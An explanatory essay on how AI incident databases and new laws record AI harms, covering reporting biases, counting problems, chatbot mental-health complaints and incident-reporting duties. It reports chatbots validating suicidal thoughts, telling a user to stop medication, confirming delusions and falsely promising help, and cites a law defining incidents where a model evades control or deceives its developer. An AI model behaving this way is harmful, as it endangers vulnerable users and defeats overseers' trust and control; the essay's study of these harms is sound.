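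The harder requirement to meet is that the harm be reported publicly. For the main source of a new entry, Atherton and McGregor rank public documents such as court filings first, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources. Firsthand social media posts come last, for cases where no other direct evidence exists and someone can preserve or corroborate the post. A woman whose benefits were wrongly cut off by an algorithm can get her case into the database without proving it if she sues, interests a journalist or posts about it publicly. If she complains only to the benefits office, there is no public source for the entry to link to.

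### Uncertain and repeated events

Even a published account often leaves out what an editor needs to know. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the problems they met editing more than 750 incidents. Outsiders can rarely see how a system was configured, and the company that ran it may have lost the logs. It may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the system.

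At that time, the basic editing method had no explicit way to deal with such uncertainty. A separate classification of technical failures did, because its annotators marked each cause as "known" or "potential" and kept the passage that supported each judgment, but it covered only 188 incidents. Under the 2026 guide, editors are to use cautious wording and editors' notes, and to reclassify or remove an entry if the evidence that AI was involved proves unsound.

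Some harms are also hard to divide into incidents. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. They describe a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating each family's case as a separate one. The database has a single entry for all the families. Another entry covers an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and a third covers one voice-cloning scam against two Canadians. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

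### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects AI incidents from news coverage instead of waiting for people to submit them. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards that could lead to incidents, and unrelated news.

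This produces far more entries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when AIID had 1,460 incidents. Some of the difference comes from repetition. The monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so a follow-up story published a month after a crash may become a second incident. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm, which AIID's editors try to keep out.

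No volunteer can dominate the monitor, but newsrooms still decide what enters it, and the OECD restricts its sources to "reputable international news outlets". In effect, the outlet's reputation substitutes for that of the person making the allegation. One entry on the OECD site records a claim that the model Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers. The software counted the claim as an incident, although the machine-written explanation describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". The monitor can therefore include an anonymous claim reported in the press while excluding a named person's unpublished complaint.

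### Who sends the reports

Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to AIID. 123 named people sent 4,932 of them (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. The count must leave some material out, since a copy of the database that the team used contained 6,787 reports. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors seem to come across them while reading and pass them on. A few set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press.

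The named contributors average 40 submissions each, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most people had submitted one report and a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. Agarwal and Nene (2025) give earlier figures, from May 2024, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Of the 657 incidents then in AIID, Daniel Atherton had submitted 23% and Khoa Lam 14%, and four named people together had submitted about half.

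The sources are more varied than the people who find them. Paeth and colleagues counted about 1,200 source websites. The eight outlets that supplied the most reports, led by *The Guardian*, accounted for 632, roughly a fifth of all reports at the time.

A prolific contributor's interests can shape the record. In 2026, reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Richards and colleagues suspect that the many entries on police technology, including seven on the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, also reflect contributors' interests, because a small team of editors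 had submitted many of the reports.

The number of articles attached to an incident also depends on the contributor, so an incident with 30 reports did not necessarily get more press attention than one with three. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that the search for articles ended when more of them added nothing new or time ran out.

People who suffered the harm are largely missing from the contributors, though some may have reported anonymously. The usual contributor is someone who reads the news. Companies know the most about how their systems fail, but they rarely contribute. McGregor attributes this to fear of lawsuits, because a frank written account of a harm could be used as evidence against the company. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, but for their own use.

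### Six stages at which a harm can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. Their example of an unlikely entry is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. It is easy to imagine how such a harm could drop out at every stage:

- Detection: an applicant sees her own refusal but not the pattern across postcodes.
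- Attribution: she blames her finances and does not suspect the software.
- Recording: the lender overwrites its old scores.
- Disclosure: an employee who notices the pattern tells nobody outside the company.
- Capture: a local newspaper runs the story, but no contributor to the database reads it.
- Scope: the story gives only statistics, so an editor files it as a general issue because it describes no specific event.

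A fatal crash of a self-driving car in the United States passes most of these stages almost automatically, since the police attend, a regulator investigates and reporters cover it. Mengesha and colleagues also expect a shocking chatbot answer that spreads online to enter the database easily. They put algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts somewhere in between.

Small differences at each stage add up to a large one. Suppose that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage, given that it passed the one before, and another kind has a 50% chance:

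0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53  0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

With these invented chances, if 1,000 harms of each kind occurred, the database would record about 531 of the first kind and 16 of the second, so the first would look 34 times as common. Nobody has measured the real chances. In practice, a harm that passes one stage may be more likely to pass the next. A lawsuit, for example, creates a record, discloses it and attracts reporters at the same time.

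The example also shows that a database can do little alone. Its staff control only capture and scope. Even if they did both perfectly, they would record only about 6% of the second kind of harm, because the rest would have dropped out earlier. Like Carmita Wood, the applicant who blames her own finances never makes a report that an editor could reject.

### Which skews have been counted

People who run and use these databases widely agree that they are skewed. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and reporting in English, and to miss harms to marginalised groups. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, also lists over-representation of large, English-speaking AI companies among its limitations. These expectations are reasonable, but the evidence for them is uneven. The figure for the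 United States comes from AIAAIC, a similar public repository, because AIID has no field for country.

| Expected skew | Closest available count | What the count lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Towards large companies | One of 16 big technology firms built or ran the system in 35% of AIID incidents | The firms' share of all AI use |
| Towards English-language reporting | The eight most common sources in AIID are American or British | A count of all reports by language |
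| Towards the United States | The country accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC incidents | The number of people at risk in each country |
| Away from vulnerable people | Vulnerable people suffered harm in 34% of AIID incidents | Their share of unrecorded harm |
| Away from slow or diffuse harm | None | Any measurement |

Richards and colleagues say that AIID's material came almost exclusively from English-language media, but they give no figure. Their observation also predates the Kosovo entries.

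Agarwal and Nene report that AIAAIC listed 424 incidents for the United States and 21 for India in May 2024, which is more than 80 times as many per person for the United States. A difference in exposure to AI is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Americans probably encounter more AI systems, and self-driving cars are far more common in the United States, but a very large number of Indians use chatbots and social media. Part of the gap may come from how AIAAIC assigns countries. The country label can refer to where an incident originated or where it had its effects, so an incident in which an American system harms people in India might be listed under the United States.

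The 34% figure for vulnerable people doesn't show that the database serves them well. Richards and colleagues defined the category broadly, including children, poor people and elderly victims of scams. The figure is also a share of recorded harm, so it doesn't measure how much harm to vulnerable people the database missed. And an entry about someone doesn't necessarily include that person's own account. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, every account came through a third party such as a journalist or a regulator.

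Atherton's work on Kosovo is among the best evidence that the databases miss harms outside the big English-speaking countries. Local journalists had already reported the Kosovo cases, which were missing from AIID only because nobody had passed them on. The number of cases found cannot be used to estimate how many are missing from other small countries, because Atherton chose Kosovo after noticing a burst of election videos. A fairer test would pick countries at random and spend the same number of hours searching each one's press.

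Researchers could also compare two databases. If one lists 60 cases of some harm, another lists 100, and 30 appear in both, then the second has caught half of the first one's cases. If it catches other cases at the same rate, there are about 200 in all:

60 × 100 ÷ 30 = 200

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. Mengesha and colleagues cite work on it but do not apply it. It would underestimate the total if applied to AIID and the OECD monitor, because both rely on much of the same press coverage and so tend to record the same cases. Harms that no journalist covers would be missing from both.

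AIID's requirement of a published source raises Anderson's problem, with press coverage serving as the marker of credibility. AIID has no investigators to check private complaints, but the rule is especially hard on people who live where the press is not free. The unfairness becomes more serious when officials treat a lack of recorded incidents as a sign of safety, which Atherton and McGregor explicitly warn against.

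### What happens after an incident

Those responsible for an incident may not respond even after it enters the database. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found 48 with at least one report that editors had tagged as a response. Of the 163 such reports, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others were comments that companies gave to journalists, or reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians.

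Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents that drew a response. Most of them involved deepfakes. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, AI-generated nude images of female students circulated among their classmates. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and the state promised new legislation. Richards and colleagues found only one response to incidents in which government agencies had harmed the public, although these included wrongful arrests. In that case, Detroit changed how its police use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

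They also suggest that organisations get better responses than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users of Twitter, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. These two cases differed in more than the victim. The 29% figure also represents only about 14 incidents. Responses reach the database by the same route as incidents, so a company that apologised privately would appear to have stayed silent.

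These findings suggest that recording a harm is not enough on its own. The Westfield families had a name for what had happened, and they also had an organised group of parents and politicians who were willing to meet them. A man the police have wrongly arrested may have a name for what happened to him, but no organised group and no politicians willing to meet him.

### Lower bounds and trends

A partial record can still be useful for some purposes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that incident databases set a lower bound on the true amount of harm. For example, a few well-documented cases are enough to show a doubtful official that facial recognition can lead to wrongful arrests.

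Strictly speaking, the argument works only if the recorded harms are real, distinct and of the kind in question. AIID accepts allegations, some of which will be false, and the OECD monitor lists some events several times. Mengesha and colleagues think so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably below the true total. They tested the databases on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them.

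| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual OECD cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The 77 OECD entries for 2025 yielded three individual cases. AIID's 12 entries consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests and three general accounts. A language model estimated how many harms each AIID entry represented, and its total rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the general accounts. That lower bound is 0.25% of the estimated 4 million conversations. The 4 million figure is rough because it assumes that figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT hold for other chatbots. But if it is close, the lower bound is almost no help in judging the size of the problem.

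Mengesha and colleagues also argue that trends survive bias better than totals do, because a bias that stays the same cancels out:

growth in recorded harm = growth in true harm × growth in the share recorded

Suppose a database records 5% of harms. If true harm rises from 1,000 cases to 1,500, recorded cases rise from 50 to 75, correctly showing a 50% increase. If true harm instead stays at 1,000 cases but the database starts recording 10% of them, recorded cases still double from 50 to 100.

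In the chatbot example, matching entries rose sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in the OECD monitor, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.7 times. Chatbot use for this kind of support rose about threefold, so the estimates imply that a smaller share of these conversations were harmful. The press mostly covers conversations that end in injury or death, so the databases and the estimates measure slightly different things. AIID's rise also can't support a trend under the paper's rule, which requires at least three matches in each year, because AIID had only two for 2024.

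There is good reason to doubt that the share of incidents recorded stays the same. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, according to its *Event Registry data* page, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect the change of method. AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's roundup for those months, and 148 between May and July. That is a rise of 37%, or 23% without the 15 incidents from Kosovo.

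One way to correct for growing press interest is to divide the number of incidents by all news about AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's data, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI events held steady. The OECD site now reports that the share has fallen. But more stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if people suffered as much harm as before.

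Trends can mislead even when every bias is stable, because harm may move from people whom the databases cover well to people whom they cover badly. At the two recording rates from the six-stage example, 53% and 1.6%, the database would record about 69 harms in a year when the well-covered group suffers 100 and the other group suffers 1,000. If those numbers changed to 50 and 2,000 the next year, it would record about 58. Recorded harm would fall by 16% even though true harm had almost doubled.

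Analysts can avoid this error by tracking each group separately. They could track patients or students because AIID lists the harmed parties. To track harm by country, they would also need editors to record where each harm took place.

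## Harms that incident records have no place for

A database can also miss a harm, however many people report it, because the harm doesn't fit the database's format. The format sets what counts as one entry, which for AI incidents is usually a single event, and lists the harm types used to sort entries.

### One event at a time

AIID requires a specific event, and AIAAIC requires a "sudden" one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from these two databases in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They warn that neither database is likely to include harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking.

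A slow harm can still enter the record if it ends in an event with a date. One entry on the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* page concerns Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal. According to her mother's lawsuit, she started using ChatGPT in 2023 for technical problems and later turned to it with suicidal thoughts, which it validated. The entry is dated 2 July 2025, the day she died. If the same conversations had only made her lonelier, there would probably have been no event to record.

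The event rule also affects conclusions about who is harmed. In most of the 499 incidents, the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues infer that users get the benefits of generative AI while others bear most of the harm. But the rule tends to leave out psychological addiction and isolation, which would mainly affect users. The researchers acknowledge that such harms may change the balance.

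The rule still has good reasons behind it. An editor can check whether an event took place, merge two accounts of it and ask what caused it. Nobody could do this with an entry such as "chatbots make teenagers lonely", because that is a claim about a population, and testing it takes a survey or a controlled study.

### Categories that arrive after the harm

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate each AIID incident for 13 types of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the types are based on a list by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

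Psychological harm was added to the tracker late, though people classifying incidents already had the concept. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early post on the AI Incident Database (AIID) blog, describes results from a previous CSET classification in which harms to psychology, civil liberties, and social and political systems together made up more than half of the incidents. The ten-part list that MIT started from had no separate heading for psychological harm.

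Adding a harm category late does less damage in this tracker than it would on a paper form, because the model can reread old reports and rate them for the new harm. But it can't recover incidents that people never submitted because the harm didn't seem to count. The tracker also uses "negligible" for both slight harm and no reported harm, so a low psychological score may only mean that the journalist never asked how the person felt.

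Even with a longer list of harms, the unit recorded is still the incident. MIT acknowledges that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement. The tracker has a category for financial loss, but a translator who loses a little more work to AI each month has no incident to record there.

Sometimes incidents show that a category is missing. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found one harm that earlier lists lacked, and named it "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online portals. The editors could easily explain what was wrong, so only the researchers' lists needed a new term.

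### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took a list of harm types designed for adults and added some that matter especially for children, including sexualization, compulsive use and dependency. But it still relied on event databases, applying the expanded list to 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a child suffered harm or plausibly could have. The OECD's automatic news monitor supplied 1,143 of these, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47.

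Each incident could have one code for harm to the child, one for wider harm to society and one for the main failure behind it. Two members of the team coded the incidents separately and then resolved their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. Both scores are below 0.80, the level usually required for firm conclusions.

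| Harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Dignity, identity and representation | 475 |
| Psychological | 409 |
| Autonomy | 135 |
| Physical and health | 85 |
| Privacy and identity | 75 |
| Other | 40 |
| Too little information to code | 112 |

Sexualization and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 475 incidents in the top row. The team traced 779 incidents (59%) to the way people deployed or governed a system, and 196 (15%) to the model's own behaviour. In one deployment failure, Snap put a chatbot in an app with many young users, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The coders found it especially hard to distinguish breaking the norms of a setting from breaking a regulation. Both count as deployment failures, so the total of 779 is probably more reliable than the counts within it.

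The figure of 1,331 is less reliable as a count of separate events. The team removed duplicates but concedes that the databases may record related events separately, and 86% of the incidents came from the OECD monitor, which contains many duplicates.

Allowing only one code for harm to the child also hides some of the psychological harm. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The team coded the harm as loss of life, a type of physical harm, and recorded the chatbot's misleadingly human design as the failure. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves the case out of the psychological harm total.

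The researchers expect their data to under-count slow harms such as dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems. The problem lies in the source material, because a child who gradually withdraws from her friends seldom produces an event that a newspaper or court would record. Missing categories can't be the main reason, since the researchers' list has types for dependency and compulsive use, and 79 incidents are coded as addiction or compulsive use. The list also has a type for desensitization, but the researchers assigned no incidents to it.

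They also call the absence of children's own accounts a "substantive gap". The gap matters most for slow harms, because a parent can see how many hours a child spends with a chatbot but not what the child gets from it. A parent may report an addiction when the child would describe a friendship, and both may be partly right.

### How two entries became 10,000 cases

Databases don't apply the event rule strictly. Some AIID entries are composites, which combine many cases or describe a general pattern. Composites record harms that no single event would reveal, but they can badly distort a count.

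Mengesha and colleagues' count of harmful chatbot conversations rose from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the twelve entries for 2025 were composites, and they produced almost all of the increase.

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* refers to "at least 10,000 AI chatbots" that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and sexualized minors. The entry's only source is CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), a news story about research by the network analysis company Graphika. The story says that the 10,000 were "sexualized, minor-presenting personas", meaning chatbot characters that play children in sexual scenarios. Graphika's *Character Flaws* says the same and treats characters that promote self-harm as a separate group, so the 10,000 does not include them. The figure is the number of characters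 that people had created, mostly on one website, not the number of conversations with them.

The language model that estimated the number of cases may not have been given the news story. By default, Mengesha and colleagues' software gives it only an incident's title, its description and the names of the parties. The title and description of Incident 975 do not separate the three harms, so the model could not have determined from them which harm the 10,000 referred to.

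The other composite, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, is based on estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are of people who may be in crisis, not people whom ChatGPT encouraged to harm themselves. They also cover users worldwide, while the count was supposed to cover only American users.

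If the model took 10,000 cases from Incident 975, as the title suggests, the other eleven entries added only 14 to the lower estimate, and nearly all of that estimate consists of sexualized characters. The extra 100,000 in the upper estimate could be a guess based on Incident 1253, whose description mentions "hundreds of thousands" of users.

A third composite, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, adds no new people. It records a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots that pose as therapists. The New York Times' *Human Therapists Prepare for Battle Against A.I. Pretenders* (2025) reports that the association's chief executive cited court cases about two teenagers. Both already have their own entries, according to an editor's note on *Incident 951*. One is the boy who died in 2024 after his relationship with the Character.AI chatbot, so the count for 2025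 may include a death from the year before.

| Matching entries for 2025 | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | 6 | Suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts |
| Safety tests | 3 | Harmful answers that testers obtained |
| Incident 951 | 1 | Two teenagers who have their own entries |
| Incident 975 | 1 | A company's count of sexualized characters |
| Incident 1253 | 1 | OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis |

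The six individual cases make up 0.06% of the lower estimate. Counting only individuals, the total rises from two in 2024 to six in 2025. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, so that each of the eight cases was equally likely to fall in either year, at least six would fall in 2025 about one time in seven:

(28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 256 ≈ 0.14

A company's estimate can be better evidence of scale than any number of personal accounts. OpenAI can search millions of conversations, while a bereaved parent usually knows about one person's. But the two kinds of evidence should not be added together. Mengesha and colleagues' separate estimate of 4 million harmful conversations cannot confirm the AIID figure, because it also depends on OpenAI's October 2025 post, including the company's own grading of its models' answers. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this harm is too private to measure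 through incident reports, and that measuring it calls for surveys and data from the companies.

The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to count as one incident, and its monitor combines cases even more freely. One entry, *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025), combines a Texas mother's lawsuit over her autistic son with a general report on harmful chatbots. Another, *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025), covers delusions as well as the harms in its title. Slow harms can be recorded this way, but a reader can't tell how many people an entry is about.

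### Complaints about delusions

In March 2025, a mother in Utah contacted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about her son. According to the record of her complaint, he was having a "delusional breakdown", and ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had been unable to find a contact number for OpenAI.

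Her complaint is public because the technology site Gizmodo requested it under freedom of information law. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, some about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. A user in Virginia described weeks of vivid stories from ChatGPT about murders, surveillance and assassination threats. When the user asked if they were real, ChatGPT either said yes or gave a poetic answer that seemed to confirm it. The user went without sleep for more than 24 hours and asked for the complaint to be treated as "a formal harm report" rather than feedback.

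Consumer complaints to the FTC go into a database for law enforcement, which held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The agency uses complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud, but it does not answer each one. Its spokesperson didn't say whether it was investigating any AI service. The complaint categories may not suit AI harms well. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), the file the agency released, a complaint about how OpenAI handles deleted data ends with what looks like the label "Other-Other Update".

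Neither news site could verify the complaints, and the FTC had removed the names. A reader can still believe parts of a complaint without believing all of it. The Virginia user knows better than anyone how frightened they were, and the chat logs would show what ChatGPT wrote. But a user in Louisiana who says that ChatGPT "intentionally" caused a delusion to extract information has no way to know that.

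A complaint from Washington state is harder to judge. The user says that ChatGPT insisted for almost an hour that they were not hallucinating, then took it back. The ending describes the complaint as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote some of it. An official might therefore reasonably trust it less. But if the user relied on ChatGPT even to write this complaint, that reliance may also be a sign of the harm.

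Other users told the FTC that losing a chatbot had hurt them. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one user reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and said a psychiatrist had seen them improve with the model's help. A record of psychological harm from chatbots would need to cover both kinds of complaint.

Families and users have also taken their accounts elsewhere. Support groups such as the Human Line Project began collecting them in 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project, an American legal organisation, lists several lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025, the trade journal Psychiatric Times (2025) included psychosis among the "iatrogenic" (caused by medical treatment) harms of chatbots. The AI Incident Database has recorded at least one individual case, that of a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. The entry, on the database's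 *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* page, has a single report.

### Whether "AI psychosis" was the missing concept

By the end of August 2025, the term "AI-induced psychosis" had entered incident records, where the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (2025) lists it alongside suicide and homicide. Like "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, the term helped strangers see that their experiences had something in common and gave journalists and lawyers a name for the pattern.

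Unlike Carmita Wood, the Utah mother could explain what was wrong. She said in March that her son had delusions and that she feared ChatGPT was making them worse, but she had no one at OpenAI to tell.

The term also overstates what people reported. Psychosis can alter perception, emotion and motivation as well as belief, but the complaints that Gizmodo published mostly describe false beliefs and distress. The Tech Justice Law Project prefers "AI delusional disorders", and its reading list includes a WIRED article titled "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis At All". The term also implies that the AI caused the illness, but the mother said only that the AI might be making her son worse.

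Some people with a complaint will not recognise themselves in the term "psychosis". A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure waited for human help that ChatGPT had falsely said was coming, but nothing in the complaint suggests psychosis. The label may also reduce the credibility of those who accept it. An official who reads that a complainant is psychotic may dismiss everything in the complaint as a symptom, including statements that the chat logs would confirm.

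The term "AI psychosis" was therefore useful for finding cases but is a poor category for recording them. "Chatbot-related delusion" would be more accurate for many of the complaints, and it leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusion, worsened it or only featured in it.

### A missing word, a missing field or missing proof

A complaint from Florida is a closer example of a missing concept. The user describes a long relationship with ChatGPT that felt like therapy and spiritual guidance, and then realising that all of it "had been generated synthetically". The user calls this negligence and emotional harm, but neither term quite covers being drawn into an intimacy that only one side could feel. Other users tried "trauma by simulation" and "epistemic gaslighting". The lack of a settled word may be bad luck, because the experience is new. It would be hermeneutical injustice only if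 unequal power had kept the word from developing. Until a word is settled, incident records can at least keep people's own descriptions.

Researchers, parents and clinicians already have words for children's dependency on chatbots, but event databases mostly leave it out. The same is true of labour displacement in the MIT tracker. These omissions could be contributory injustice if the people affected had asked for the harms to be recorded and those in charge had refused. Nothing in these cases shows that this happened, and MIT states openly what its tracker omits. Regular surveys, unlike a new harm type, would help in both cases, especially if researchers put some of the questions to children themselves.

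Terms for delusions exist and some records use them, but nobody knows how often chatbots are the cause. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% doesn't show this, because some people would show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week without a chatbot. If 0.07% of users would have shown them anyway, ChatGPT would have added no cases. If the background rate were 0.05%, ChatGPT could account for up to 160,000 of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's figure.

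OpenAI could find out by following similar users on two versions of ChatGPT, one more inclined to agree with them, and comparing how many develop new signs. In the meantime, a database could record what the chatbot said separately from its effect on the person, much as AIID's classification of technical failures separates known causes from potential ones. In the Utah case, the chat logs could show that ChatGPT told a man to stop taking his medication, even if no one ever learns how much that affected his illness.

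## Who may report an AI harm under the law

The Utah mother took her complaint about ChatGPT to a general consumer protection agency. Three newer laws set up channels specifically for AI: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each requires certain companies to report serious harm. Each also lets other people send in reports or complaints, but officials are required to do much less with these.

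### What the three laws require

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to physical or mental health, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that Article 55 puts a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Article 85 lets anyone complain that somebody has broken the Act.

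In the two American states, the duty falls on frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. They must report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines four kinds:

- Catastrophe: a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evaded control.
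- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury.
- Deception of the developer by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

California's threshold for catastrophe is likewise fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

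| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who else may | Anyone may complain of a breach | Any member of the public | Any member of the public |
| Deadline for companies | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
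| What officials publish | No public reports of incidents required | Anonymous totals, yearly from January 2027 | Anonymous totals, yearly from January 2028 |
| Applies from | August 2025 for general-purpose models, otherwise August 2026, with most high-risk rules later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the state's new AI office "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. Its yearly totals cover only incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public could go unreviewed and be left out of the published figures. Journalists could not obtain that report through the state's freedom of information law, because incident reports are exempt. Gizmodo used the federal equivalent to obtain the Utah mother's complaint.

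Officials could reasonably read developers' reports first, since developers have logs that the public does not. But a company's report is better evidence that a harm occurred than that none did, and an official who reads only companies' reports cannot check what they leave out.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed part of the EU's AI Act. Articles 73 and 85 were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, the duty in Article 73 probably has little practical effect, since no system has to be classified as high-risk yet.

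Under the amended text reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

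The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but it had published only a draft by July 2026. At that point, several member states still had not named the authorities that would receive the reports.

### One refused benefit under three laws

Suppose a woman who cares for her disabled son applies for housing benefit. The benefits office uses an AI system it bought from a supplier, and the system treats the irregular income that many carers have as a sign of fraud. The office refuses her claim.

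In the EU, access to essential public services is a high-risk use of AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The supplier would have to report the refusal if it breached laws protecting fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, so discrimination against carers could plausibly count, but an ordinary mistake would not. The supplier would also have to find out about the refusal, but it probably never deals with claimants, and a single refusal looks to the benefits office like a correct decision about a doubtful claim.

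The woman could complain under Article 85 without waiting for the supplier. She apparently would not have to show any damage, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*. She would need to suspect that an AI system was involved and have grounds to think someone had broken the Act. Authorities must take such complaints "into account" when they supervise the market, according to EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, but this does not entitle her to a decision on hers. If the office already had the system before December 2027, most of the rules she might invoke may not apply until 2030. She is much more likely to get the money through an ordinary appeal against the refusal.

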